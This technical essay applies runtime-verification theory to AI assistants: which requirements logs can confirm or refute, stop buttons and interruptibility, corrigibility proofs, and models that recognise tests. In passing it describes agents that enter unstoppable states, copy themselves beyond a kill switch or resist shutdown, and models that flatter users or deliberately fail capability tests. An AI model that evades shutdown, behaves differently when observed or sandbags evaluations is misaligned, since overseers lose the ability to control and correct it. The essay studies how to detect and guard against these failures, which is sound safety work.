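| Its last event is an answer | dense, with a dense complement | no |

The third property is not confirmable, because the run "request, answer" has it but could lose it with another event. It is also not refutable, because the run "request, request, answer" lacks it but could gain it with another answer. It is still monitorable, because any log can continue with "answer, request", which rules it out permanently. The fourth property can switch between true and false with each new event, so no log is enough to confirm or refute it.

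The same paper measures how complicated the family of all monitorable properties is when we know a property only by checking which strings have it. A property is monitorable if, for every string u, there is a continuation v such that all continuations of v have the property or all of them lack it. This condition has the pattern "for all, there exists, for all", which places the family in a class called Π⁰₃. For finite strings, the family is Π⁰₃-complete, so no equivalent condition has a simpler pattern. Someone who checks one string after another therefore cannot always settle whether a property is monitorable, even if they can change their answer any number of times before settling.

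The family is far more complicated in another space the paper constructs, which has no countable list of basic open sets. The family is Π¹₁-complete there, so any such condition must refer to all infinite sequences as well as to individual strings.

Deciding whether a property is monitorable is easier when the property has a finite description, such as a Büchi automaton. This is a machine with finitely many states that accepts an infinite trace if it visits certain states infinitely often. Diekert and colleagues report that deciding monitorability is PSPACE-complete for properties given by Büchi automata. A program can therefore check monitorability before anyone builds a monitor, though the check may take too long for large automata.

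### Adding a deadline

We can make the requirement refutable by allowing at most ten ticks between a request and the next answer. The log "request" followed by eleven ticks is then a bad prefix. A monitor can detect violations by counting the ticks since the oldest unanswered request. It needs 13 states: one for when no request is pending, eleven for the counts from 0 to 10, and one for "violated". If a second request arrives three ticks after the first and no answer comes, the monitor outputs "violated" at the eleventh tick after the first request, only eight ticks after the second.

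As long as the clock keeps running, every run that meets the deadline also meets the original requirement. But an assistant that answers after eleven ticks meets the original requirement and misses the deadline, which no later behaviour can undo. A longer deadline doesn't solve this. If the first request waits one tick, the second two ticks, and so on, the assistant answers every request but eventually misses any fixed deadline.

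Companies may prefer to promise an average response time, but this brings the original difficulty back. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, compare several ways to measure response time over an infinite run:

| Claim about the run | What refutes it |
|---|---|
| No response takes more than v ticks | a request that has waited longer |
| No response takes less than v ticks | one faster response |
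| The long-run average is at most v ticks | no finite log |
| The long-run average is at least v ticks | no finite log |

Enough fast responses can bring the assistant's average response time down, however slow it has been, and enough slow ones can raise it again. A service agreement can avoid this problem by specifying an average for each calendar month. A log of the whole month is then enough to determine whether the assistant met it.

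### Verdicts in the limit

Another option is to give up final verdicts. The limiting methods described at the start may change their output finitely many times and need not indicate when they have settled. For "approve occurs and send never occurs", a method can output "yes" if the log contains an approve but no send, and "no" otherwise. It starts with "no" and changes at most twice, so it settles on the correct answer on every run, including the compliant runs, for which no monitor can give a final verdict.

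In general, according to Kelly, a question has a method of this kind if each possible answer is a countable union of differences between open sets. The approve–send property is one such difference, the traces with an approve minus the traces with a send. Its negation is the union of two such differences, the traces without an approve and the traces with a send.

The requirement to answer every request does not meet this condition. Suppose some method settled on the correct answer in every run. We could then defeat it as follows:

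1. Give it a request, then only ticks until it outputs "no". It must do so eventually, because otherwise it would be wrong about the run in which the ticks continue forever.
2. Give it an answer, then only ticks until it outputs "yes". It must do so eventually for the same reason.
3. Return to the first step, and repeat forever.

The assistant answers every request in the resulting run, but the method outputs "no" infinitely often, so it never settles on "yes".

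If the assistant ignores a request forever, an observer can still eventually settle on a correct guess about which one. The observer guesses that the oldest waiting request will never be answered, and drops that guess if the answer arrives. If the assistant answers every request, the observer may keep making wrong guesses about one request after another.

To settle on success as well, the observer needs a further assumption, such as that the assistant will receive only finitely many requests before the company retires it. A method can then output "yes" when no request is waiting and "no" otherwise, and its output will change at most once after the last request. But a user who is still waiting cannot tell whether the current "no" is temporary or final.

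Without that assumption, the output of the same method can keep changing forever. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart proposed a logic, RV-LTL, that gives such provisional verdicts by treating the log as though the run had ended. Amjad and colleagues criticise it with the example of a flashing light that must be on infinitely often. The provisional verdict is "true" if the log stops while the light is on and "false" if it stops while the light is off, even though the light behaves the same way throughout.

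A limiting method also works for a promise to answer every request within some unspecified deadline. Assuming the clock never stops, the method conjectures that the longest wait so far is the maximum. If the promise holds, the longest wait can increase only finitely often, so the conjecture eventually stops changing; otherwise, it keeps changing. No finite log can confirm or refute the promise, because the next request may wait longer than all the others.

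### Thirty requirements for agentic systems

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, list 30 requirements in temporal logic for systems of cooperating agents. A host agent receives a user's prompt, divides the work into sub-tasks, passes these to other agents and tools, and combines the results. Sixteen requirements concern the host agent, and fourteen concern the states that a sub-task passes through, such as "ready", "in progress" and "failed". The table classifies eight of them for a system that may receive prompts forever:

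| Requirement | Published category | What a finite log can do |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt eventually gets a response | liveness | neither confirm nor refute |
| Every prompt leads to a clarification or a plan | completeness | neither confirm nor refute |
| Every call to another agent eventually gets a response | fairness | neither confirm nor refute |
| Every new sub-task eventually completes, ends in error or is cancelled | liveness | confirm for one sub-task, but not for all |
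| The host agent uses an outside agent or tool only after validating it | safety | refute |
| A sub-task completes only if it was in progress | safety | refute |
| A failed sub-task with no fallback next goes to a retry, an error or a cancellation | transition constraint | refute |
| The host agent can reach a state in which it replies | reachability | confirm, if it replies |

The published categories don't show which requirements a monitor can check. Fifteen of the thirty formulas have the form "whenever p happens, q eventually follows", including all those listed under completeness and fairness. Thirteen are refutable, including the three transition constraints. The remaining two concern reachability, which depends on what the system could do, not only on what it does in one run. The reachability requirement in the table is worded as a reply being "always possible", but its formula requires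 only that a reply is possible from the initial state. A single reply confirms the formula but does not show that a reply remains possible later.

Some requirements need only a small change to become refutable. Allegrini and colleagues allow a call to another agent to end with a timeout instead of a result. If the specification also stated the length of the timeout, a log could show that a call had passed that limit without returning or timing out.

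Their model of a sub-task can also help to confirm properties. In the model, "error" is a permanent state. If we assume that the software follows the model, a log in which a sub-task reaches "error" confirms that this sub-task will never complete. Bollig gives a similar example, a system that produces either an error or an r signal, exactly once, and then only p signals. Once the observer sees r, the log confirms that no error will ever occur. Without knowledge of the system, no log could confirm this.

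### Should specifications contain only refutable requirements?

According to *Monitorability for Runtime Verification* (2023), people who monitor software commonly focus on safety properties because every violation of one can be detected in finite time. We could go further and allow only safety properties in a specification.

The case for this rule is strongest when the customer can check only the log. A provider who promises to answer "eventually" can ignore a request for years without provably breaking the promise. Few customers would accept an answer that took a thousand years, so they have some deadline in mind, and writing it down makes the promise enforceable. Safety properties are also easier to prove than liveness properties. Henzinger and colleagues explain that a proof of safety needs only an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A proof of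 liveness usually also needs a quantity that keeps decreasing until the required event happens.

The main objection is that a system can satisfy prohibitions by doing nothing. Alpern and Schneider observe that a safety property can never require something to happen at some unspecified time. For example, each of the thirteen refutable requirements in Allegrini and colleagues' list restricts how the system may act or what may follow a particular state, so a host agent that accepts prompts and then does nothing satisfies them all.

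Supporters of the rule can reply that deadlines rule out the idle agent, since a log with a running clock shows when an answer is overdue. But designers may not know what deadline to set, because response times depend on outside tools, network load and people. They may still be able to prove that every task eventually ends. Such a proof rules out the failure Allegrini and colleagues describe, in which two agents pass a task back and forth forever. It holds however fast the system runs, and designers can give it before the system has produced any logs.

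The rule therefore suits a contract about a system the customer cannot inspect, provided the contract includes deadlines. It suits a design document less well, because it would exclude requirements the developers could prove from the code or a model.

Even in a contract, it can be worth keeping the original requirement to answer every request alongside the ten-tick deadline. Once the assistant has missed the deadline, nothing it does can repair the violation, so the deadline no longer gives it a reason to answer that request, but the original requirement still does.

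## A dangerous capability and a working off-switch

Almost every requirement so far was true or false of a single run. "The model can write working malware" and "the operator can always stop the assistant" are about what a system could do. If nobody asks for malware or presses the stop button during a run, the log doesn't show whether the model could have written the malware or whether the button would have worked. As *Adventures in Monitorability* (2019) points out, a system may behave differently each time it runs, so one trace does not show everything it could do.

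### Processes and observations

Achilleos and Kyriakou describe such systems as processes. As in Abramsky's work, a process specifies which events are possible in each state and which states each event can lead to. If the same event can lead to several states, the choice between them is hidden. A process with no possible events is finished.

An observation is a finite piece of evidence about a process, such as "it can produce the trace 'request, answer'". For each observation o, let O(o) be the set of processes that satisfy it. These sets can serve as the basic open sets of a topology if every process satisfies at least one observation, and any process that satisfies two observations also satisfies a single observation that implies both. For logs, the second condition held because the longer of two prefixes of the same log implies the shorter.

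Under these conditions, the confirmable properties of processes are exactly the unions of the sets O(o). The proof is the same as for logs, with O(o) in place of [u].

The theorem does not specify what counts as an observation. For an off-switch, that depends on whether a tester can only run the system repeatedly, can try several events from the same state, or can also record that an event was impossible.

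### One success and any number of failures

Suppose a tester can start the system from the same state as often as they like and record what happens. An observation is then a finite set of traces, and the system satisfies the observation if it can produce every trace in the set. A single trace would not be enough, because an assistant may be able to produce both "request, answer" and "request, send", and no one trace shows that it can do both.

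"The model can do X" can be confirmed by one trace that contains X, but no finite set of traces can refute it. Suppose testers record finitely many traces from a model that cannot do X. A second model could do everything the first can and also have one further branch, on which it does X. The second model can produce all the recorded traces too, so they do not rule out X.

The same argument applies to any other limit on what a system can do. Any property confirmed by a set of traces also holds of every system that can produce those traces, whatever else that system can do. Testers can therefore refute "the assistant cannot send after a revocation" with one run, but no number of runs can confirm it.

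Language models usually pick each token (a word or part of a word) at random. Unless the sampling method excludes unlikely tokens, every token has some chance of being picked, so the model can, in the strictest sense, write any text, including a working exploit. When evaluators say a model can do something, they mean it can do it often enough to matter. A single success might be luck, so it is convincing only for a task that is very unlikely to be completed by accident, such as a break-in that takes many correct steps.

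Limiting the length of prompts and replies would make the question decidable in principle, just as limiting the length of the record did for logs. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 prompts of twenty tokens, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them.

### How evaluators argue that a capability is absent

Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe the same asymmetry in practice. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Tests have shown that language models have surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols, for example. But in 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all warned that their evaluations could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities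 in their models.

Unwelcome behaviour has also appeared after testing. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations failed to detect that GPT-4o flattered users excessively and even affirmed unhealthy behaviour. In one competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems.

An argument for absence usually has the form "if the model could do X, our tests would have shown it". This is a sequent:

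the model can do X ⊢ these tests produce X

The record of failed tests shows that the right-hand side is false. The conclusion that the model cannot do X then depends on the sequent, which the failures themselves do not support. Evaluators support it by making a serious effort to elicit the capability, that is, to get the model to show it. Casper and Mindermann mention several methods, which amount to testing different systems:

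| System tested | What a success shows | What failures leave open |
|---|---|---|
| the released model | users can get X from it | a prompt that gets around its safeguards |
| a "helpful-only" version, without safeguards that make it refuse | the model could do X if it did not refuse | a better prompt, or useful tools |
| the model with tools | the model can do X with these tools | other tools, or more time |
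| the model with small changes to its weights or activations | someone able to make these changes can get X | larger changes |

A failure in the second row is stronger evidence than one in the first, because refusals no longer explain it. The evaluators could also test the sequent by hiding a known capability in a model and checking whether their methods find it, but they would still have to assume that the methods work equally well on capabilities nobody planted. A model that recognises a test and deliberately fails it would also make the sequent false.

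A safety margin is another way to deal with the uncertainty. Suppose any model that can carry out a complete cyberattack can also carry out its first stage. A developer can then decide to add protections as soon as a model manages the first stage. This trigger is confirmable, and it should come before the full capability does. The margin works only if the easier capability appears first and the developer tests often enough to catch a model that has it but not yet the full capability. Failing at the first stage still doesn't prove that a model can't do it. Casper and Mindermann list practical thresholds for unacceptable capabilities among the problems that still need research.

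Developers can also act without waiting for proof that a dangerous capability is present or absent. When Anthropic issued its 2025 warning, it also announced that it was activating stricter protections. Under such a policy, the developer needs an argument that the capability is absent to leave the protections off.

A set of failed tests therefore supports only the claim that a particular version of the model, with particular tools and a particular amount of effort, did not do X. This is why Casper and Mindermann want evaluation reports to state the system version, the environment, the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success. These details matter for later decisions because a new tool or a better prompt can make an old negative result irrelevant without any change to the model's weights.

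### Three assistants with the same traces

Now consider the stop button. Let *stop* be the event that the operator presses the button and the assistant halts. Each of the following assistants handles one request and is finished after a *send* or a *stop*:

| Assistant | State after the request |
|---|---|
| A | always a state in which both *send* and *stop* are possible |
| B | either a state in which only *send* is possible, or one in which only *stop* is possible |
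| C | either a state in which both are possible, or one in which only *send* is possible |

The operator can stop A at any time between the request and the email. B and C may make a hidden choice after which the button no longer works. For example, they may hand the email to a background program that the button doesn't stop.

A and B are Achilleos and Kyriakou's example of two processes with equal traces, but with different event names. All three assistants can produce "request, send" and "request, stop", and nothing longer, so no set of traces can distinguish an assistant that keeps its stop option from one that may lose it.

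### Trying several events from one state

A simulation observation is a finite tree of events instead of a set of traces. A process satisfies the tree if it can match every branch and, wherever the tree divides, can follow all the branches from the same state. More exactly, a process p simulates a tree q if, for every event a that leads from q to a smaller tree q′, a can also lead from p to some process that simulates q′.

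One tree begins with a request and then branches into a *send* and a *stop*. Like Abramsky's formula for an assistant that can either answer or send, this tree requires a single state that allows both events. A satisfies it and B does not, so simulation observations can distinguish A from B, although traces cannot.

A trace is a tree with only one branch, so simulation observations can confirm everything that traces can. These observations also meet the two conditions for a topology, because every process satisfies the empty tree, and a process that satisfies two trees also satisfies the tree we get by joining them at the root.

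But no tree distinguishes A from C. After the request, C can reach the same state as A, so it can match anything A can do. A can also match C's other state, because A's state allows a *send* too. A simulation observation can therefore show that the operator has a working button after some hidden choice, but not that the operator has one after every hidden choice.

### Can the operator always reach a stop?

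A more general requirement is that a stop remains reachable from every state the assistant can reach. *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024) explains how temporal logic expresses such requirements with the operators A G E F: for every path (A) and every state on it (G), there is some path from that state (E) that eventually (F) reaches the desired event. We exempt assistants that have already finished, since they have nothing left to stop.

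No simulation observation can confirm this requirement. Suppose an assistant meets it and satisfies some tree. We can add one option to its initial state, a *tick* that leads to a state in which the assistant ticks forever and nobody can stop it. The new assistant can still do everything the old one could, so it satisfies the same tree, but it violates the requirement.

No simulation observation can refute the requirement either. Suppose an assistant violates the requirement and satisfies some tree. We build another assistant that has only the branches of this tree and add a *stop* to each of its unfinished states. The new assistant also satisfies the tree, but it meets the requirement.

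These arguments apply to every assistant and every tree, so in the simulation topology every process lies on the boundary of the requirement, just as every trace lay on the boundary of "the assistant answers every request".

A tester cannot refute the requirement by pressing the button and seeing that nothing happens, because the trees contain only events that a process can perform. They cannot record a refusal, meaning that an event was impossible in some state.

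### Letting the tester record refusals

Ready simulation adds refusals by requiring that the process and the tree allow exactly the same events at each matched state. Achilleos and Kyriakou show that it doesn't give a topology in general. Every finite tree ends, so a process that matches one must be able to finish. An assistant that can never finish satisfies none of these observations, which violates the condition that every process satisfy at least one. The same problem arises for complete simulation, which requires only that the process be finished exactly where the tree is.

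Finite-depth bisimulation avoids the problem by comparing the process with the tree only for a fixed number of steps. At depth 0, any two processes match. At depth k + 1, two processes match if, for every step either one can take, the other can take a step with the same event such that the resulting states match at depth k. An observation consists of a tree and a depth, and it now includes the fact that the process has no options within that depth beyond those in the tree.

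At depth 1, a tester can confirm that an assistant is finished, because an assistant matches the empty tree only if it has no possible events. At depth 2, the tester can distinguish A from C, because after a request C may enter a state that refuses *stop*, and A has no such state.

Achilleos and Kyriakou also describe the observations as formulas of Hennessy–Milner logic. ⟨a⟩φ means that event a can lead to some state where φ holds, and [a]φ means that φ holds in every state a can lead to. Simulation observations correspond to formulas without [a], and finite-depth bisimulation observations correspond to formulas of the full logic. A satisfies [request]⟨stop⟩, "after every request, *stop* is possible", but B and C do not. The full logic can express the negation of each of its formulas, so every property that a single formula expresses is decidable by observation.

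The next table shows what each kind of observation can do. "Request" refers to the first event, and "decide" means both confirm and refute.

| Property | Sets of traces | Simulation | Finite-depth bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Send* is possible at some point | confirm | confirm | confirm |
| After some request, both *send* and *stop* are possible | neither | confirm | decide |
| After every request, *stop* is possible | neither | neither | decide |
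| *Stop* is possible at once in every unfinished state | neither | neither | refute |
| From every unfinished state, a *stop* can still be reached | neither | neither | neither |

The last row remains "neither" because each observation has a fixed depth. An assistant that has met the requirement for k steps and can continue may enter an unstoppable state at the next step, and one that has refused to stop for k steps may still allow a stop later. But for assistants like A, B and C, whose runs all end within two events, an observation of depth 3 settles the question.

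The requirement in the fourth row is more useful to an operator. The button must work at once, so a single unfinished state that refuses *stop* violates the requirement. As with the deadline for answering requests, the requirement is refutable because complying later no longer satisfies it.

### Saving and copying an assistant

Trying both *send* and *stop* from the same state takes two copies of the assistant, which testers can often make because it is software. They can save the model's weights, the conversation, any memory files and the machine that runs the tools, then start several copies from the saved state. Some commercial systems already have suitable features. According to Casper and Mindermann, Z.AI's AutoGLM runs its agents in the cloud so that every action can be replayed, and Tencent Cloud gives each session its own virtual machine.

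The rest of the world is harder to copy. If the assistant has emailed someone and is waiting for a reply, the tester cannot save and restart that person. The tester can simulate the correspondent instead, but then the test covers only the assistant's behaviour in the simulation.

Repeated runs can sometimes replace copies. Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb (2023), in *If At First You Don't Succeed*, study monitors that combine the records of several runs. One example is a server whose actions include receiving a query and closing the connection. Suppose its initial state must not allow both actions. If one run begins with "receive" and another begins with "close", the two together show that the server violates this requirement, since both began in the same state.

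Now suppose that after receiving a query, the server must never be in a state where it can either service the query or allocate memory. The runs "receive, service" and "receive, allocate" do not refute this, because "receive" may have led to a different state each time. They would refute it if "receive" always led to the same state. Achilleos and colleagues let the monitor use such assumptions about individual events and show how to calculate from a formula how many runs the monitor needs.

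If we make the same assumption about our assistants, that a request always leads to the same state, then the runs "request, send" and "request, stop" prove that both options are available in that state. A tester can make the assumption more plausible by fixing the random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices) and restoring the same files before each run. Differences in timing or in the replies of outside services could still lead to different states.

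Refusals raise two further problems. First, a button that has not worked after ten ticks may work after eleven, so the tester needs a deadline after which a missing *stop* counts as a refusal. Second, to confirm that the button works after every request, the tester has to know that the copies have made every possible hidden choice. Some researchers who study concurrent systems reject such tests as impossible to implement. In software, a tester who controls the random seed can at least try all its values, but a 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion of them.

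A tester who does not control the hidden choices can refute "after every request, *stop* is possible" but cannot confirm it. One run in which assistant C enters its second state and ignores the button refutes it, but a thousand runs in which the button works do not show that C lacks the second state.

### A switch outside the agent

Regulators and developers already ask for off-switches of this kind. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. In their companion report on AI agents, Casper and Mindermann define interruptibility as human operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through a mechanism the agent cannot tamper with. Because "at any point" covers every state the agent could reach, no series of successful tests can confirm interruptibility unless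 the length of runs is limited.

The system's design can provide the missing guarantee, as it did for the gate that blocks emails after a revocation. Guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running kill switches on a control plane separate from the agent, for example in the infrastructure that hosts it. If this infrastructure can shut down the agent's virtual machine whatever the agent is doing, every running state allows a *stop*. As with the gate, the engineering still has to be tested, including whether the agent can reach the switch.

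The guarantee covers only what runs on that machine. If the agent has started a copy of itself on a rented server, shutting down the virtual machine leaves the copy running. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo its actions. A requirement that the operator be able to reverse every action has the same form as the requirement to reach a stop, except that the desired event is the return of the earlier situation. The operator can restore a deleted file from a backup but cannot make a recipient forget an email, so an assistant that can send email cannot meet this requirement in full.

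### Nayebi's results on corrigible agents

An external switch is less useful if the agent tries to prevent people from using it. Nate Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, does not try to get it pressed, builds only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its task. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes to achieve this by giving an agent five separate objectives: deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task.

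In a one-round game, the agent can act immediately and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person's decision. The first objective gives the agent +1 for waiting and −1 otherwise. Let α₁ to α₅ be the weights of the five objectives, and suppose the value of the task lies between −B and B. If the agent waits rather than choosing another option, it gains 2α₁ on the first objective, loses nothing on the second, and loses at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ on the other three. If 2α₁ exceeds this sum, an agent that maximises the total always waits.

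Nayebi extends the result to several rounds and to objectives the agent has learned imperfectly. The bound on the probability of failure then contains the factor 1 + γ⁻¹ + … + γ^−(T−1), where T is the number of rounds and γ < 1 is the discount applied to each later round. For γ = 0.3 and ten rounds, this factor is about 73,000, so the bound is informative only if the learning errors are extremely small.

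These theorems concern agents built to this design. An attacker might alter the objectives, so Nayebi also asks whether a program could examine any given agent and its environment and determine whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. No program can do this for every agent. For any program P, we can construct an agent that runs P step by step and resists shutdown if P halts. This agent violates corrigibility exactly when P halts, so a program that could check every agent would solve the halting problem. (Rice's theorem extends this kind of result to almost every question about what a program computes.)

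As with halting, a program that simulates longer and longer runs will eventually find a violation if one is possible, but will search forever if none is. Nayebi also considers overseers with access to an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer. The problem remains undecidable for them if the agents can consult the same oracle. In the proof of this corollary, Nayebi classifies "the agent may violate corrigibility" as a statement of the form "for all times, …", which is the form of a refutable property, but the argument establishes this for the negation, "the agent never violates corrigibility".

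To make the problem solvable, Nayebi limits the check to a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon, and claims that a fast randomised program can determine whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. The proposed program runs the agent many times, adds noise to each result to protect private data, and reports "safe" if the average rate of violations is below one quarter. But an agent that resists shutdown in one run out of ten would almost always pass this test. With enough runs, such a test can distinguish an agent that never violates corrigibility from one that does so at least half the time, but not from one that does so rarely.

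Choosing a lower threshold would not make the claim true in general. Suppose an agent assigns random true-or-false values to the variables of a logical formula, and resists shutdown if and only if these values make the formula true. The probability that it resists is zero exactly when no values make the formula true. A fast, reliable test for zero probability would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

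A horizon of H steps makes the question decidable if the agent and its environment use a limited number of random bits and each step takes a limited time. A program can then try every combination of bits and look for a violation. With 100 random bits, this means about 10^30 runs. An agent that waits until step H + 1 before it resists shutdown will still pass this check.

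## A model that must behave the same whether or not it is being tested

Evaluators test a model to predict how it will behave in use, and that prediction can be wrong if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Anthropic's constitution therefore asks Claude models to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed" (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). One successful run can confirm a capability, but this requirement concerns how the model's behaviour compares across runs.

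### A requirement on pairs of runs

Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay an invoice. We split *request* into two events. A *test request* contains a cue that someone is testing the assistant, and a *plain request* does not. Let T be the set of all traces the assistant can produce. For a trace t, let x(t) be the text of the first request, and let b(t) be the relevant behaviour, which is the assistant's first action after that request. This is *answer* if the assistant asks for approval, *send* if it pays without asking, and "nothing" if ten ticks pass first. Write x ~ x′ if two texts are the same except for cues of testing. The requirement is:

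for all t and t′ in T, if x(t) ~ x(t′), then b(t) = b(t′).

Someone has to decide which differences between prompts are only cues that the model is being tested. "This is a test" is such a cue. "This is a dummy account, so pay whatever you like" also suggests a test, but it changes what the assistant is allowed to do, so a different response may be correct.

The log "plain request, send" neither satisfies nor violates the requirement, because the assistant may or may not also pay without asking in tests. No property of single traces can express the requirement. If one did, a system would meet the requirement exactly when all its traces had that property. A system with only one possible trace always meets the requirement, because it has no second trace in which it could behave differently. Every trace would therefore have the property, and every system would meet the requirement. But a system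 that can produce both "test request, answer" and "plain request, send" for the same invoice violates it.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for requirements of this kind. A hyperproperty is a set of systems, each of which is a set of traces. The paper's main examples come from computer security. One is noninterference, which requires that the commands of high-clearance users have no effect on what low-clearance users see. In our requirement, the cue corresponds to the high-clearance users' commands, and the relevant behaviour to what the low-clearance users see.

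An observation is now a finite set of finite traces, as it was for a tester who can restart the assistant. A hyperproperty is a safety hyperproperty if every system that violates it can produce some observation that no compliant system can produce. It is k-safety if such an observation never needs more than k traces. Ordinary safety properties are 1-safety. Our requirement is 2-safety because the two logs "test request, answer" and "plain request, send" are enough to refute it.

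No finite set of paired runs can confirm that an assistant behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, because another assistant could produce all the same runs and still treat one further invoice differently when tested. No number of failed tests can rule out a capability, for the same reason. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) proves a general version of this for requirements written in temporal logic. Apart from trivial cases, observers can at most refute a requirement that begins with "for all runs", and can at most confirm one that begins with "there exist runs".

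A monitor that reads one live run can neither confirm nor refute this property, so it would output "not yet known" forever. Any run could come from a system with no other runs, which complies, or from a system that behaves differently on a matching input, which doesn't.

### Running two copies side by side

Testers can do better if they can save the assistant's state. They can then start two copies from that state, add the cue to one copy's request, and record both logs as one sequence of paired events. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a k-safety hyperproperty of a system corresponds to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. A monitor for the paired log only needs to store each copy's first action, and it outputs "violated" if the two actions differ.

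A company could do this during live use by copying the assistant whenever a real request arrives and sending the copy the same request with the cue added. The copy's tools would have to be simulated, or it might pay the invoice a second time. Both assistants have to start from the same state, because otherwise a difference in behaviour might come from a different memory file rather than from the cue.

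If the assistant is deterministic and the list of inputs is finite, testers can also confirm the requirement for that list. With 1,000 tasks and 20 cues, this takes 21,000 runs, since each task is run once without a cue and once with each cue. The result would not cover a new wording of a cue, which would be outside the list.

Engineers could try to guarantee that a model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested by removing every cue that distinguishes the two cases before the model reads the text. The two copies of the text would then be identical, so a deterministic model would respond to them identically. However, a filter that can delete a sentence about testing cannot easily fix a task that looks artificial.

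### When the model samples its outputs

Two identical texts count as matching, so the definition also requires the assistant to treat the same input the same way every time. A model that samples its outputs will usually fail this without recognising any test. For such a model, we can require equal probabilities instead:

if x ~ x′, then Pr(b | x) = Pr(b | x′) for every behaviour b.

This is close to what Clarkson and Schneider call probabilistic noninterference. In their analysis, traces can record the probability of each step, so a finite observation can still refute the requirement if the system has finitely many states. Testers who can't see those probabilities have only a sample of outputs from each condition. If *answer* and *send* both have some chance of occurring in each condition, any mixture of results is possible whether or not the probabilities are equal, so the samples can make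 equality implausible but cannot strictly refute it.

Suppose testers run the same invoice task 100 times in each condition:

| Condition | Runs | Payments without asking |
|---|---|---|
| with the cue | 100 | 8 |
| without the cue | 100 | 20 |

The difference is 12 percentage points. If the cue had no effect, the best estimate of the common rate would be 28 out of 200, or 14%, and the difference between two samples of this size would have a standard deviation of √(0.14 × 0.86 × 2/100), or about 4.9 points. The observed difference is about 2.4 standard deviations. A difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that the cue has an effect.

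If the assistant had paid without asking 14 times in each condition, the testers would have had much weaker evidence that the two rates were equal, because a true difference of nearly ten points in either direction would still fit the data. A usable requirement therefore needs a tolerance, such as "the two rates differ by at most two points".

Averages over many tasks can hide violations. If the cue raises the rate from 10% to 20% on half of the tasks and lowers it from 20% to 10% on the other half, the average stays at 15%.

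### "For every run there exists another"

We could avoid probabilities by requiring only that every behaviour possible without the cue is also possible with it. This requirement has the form "for every run there exists another". It is very weak, because an assistant that pays without asking in 99% of runs without the cue and 1% of runs with it satisfies the requirement.

An update can also break this version by removing options. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that randomly outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, so either output is possible whatever the secret is. If a programmer removes the options of outputting 0 and 1, the program always reveals the secret. Similarly, an assistant that may either ask or pay in both conditions satisfies the weak requirement, but it stops satisfying it if an update makes it always ask in tests and always pay otherwise. Removing possible runs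 can never break the "for all pairs" version.

The forms also differ in what a finite set of runs can show:

| Form | Example | Finite set of runs |
|---|---|---|
| for all pairs | matching inputs always get the same behaviour | can refute |
| there exists a pair | some matching inputs get different behaviour | can confirm |
| for every run there exists another | every behaviour possible without the cue is possible with it | can do neither |

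In the last row, a later run may supply a missing match or have no match itself. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) points out that generalised noninterference, a security policy of this kind, is not k-safety for any k. *Monitoring hyperproperties with circuits* (2022) describes monitors for a simpler class of requirements and leaves this mix of "for all" and "there exists" as a goal for later work.

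Fixing the set of runs in advance removes some of the difficulty. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (2024) assigns each run to one of a fixed set of locations, which lets its monitors handle some mixed requirements. For example, if a company runs exactly ten copies of the assistant, a monitor that reads all ten logs can wait until all the ten-tick deadlines have passed and then check whether each plain run has a match among the ten, but its verdict covers only those ten runs.

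*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) also lets the monitor construct traces by a fixed rule and compare them with the observed ones. This helps when the rule determines what the second trace should be, for example a reordering of the first. We have no such rule for what a language model would have done without the cue, so we have to get that trace by running the model.

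### Whether models recognise tests

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured recognition of evaluations by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in two ways. They gave complete records of the model's runs to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. They also checked how often the model's reasoning included an unprompted statement that its alignment was being evaluated.

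| Source of the runs | Classified as an evaluation | Awareness stated in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% |

The model could therefore identify nearly every test when asked, although in most of them it seldom mentioned being tested. Its judgements seemed to rest largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

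Recognition of tests also appears in models' activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six open-weight models. The classifiers separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* found that this kind of signal grew with model size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

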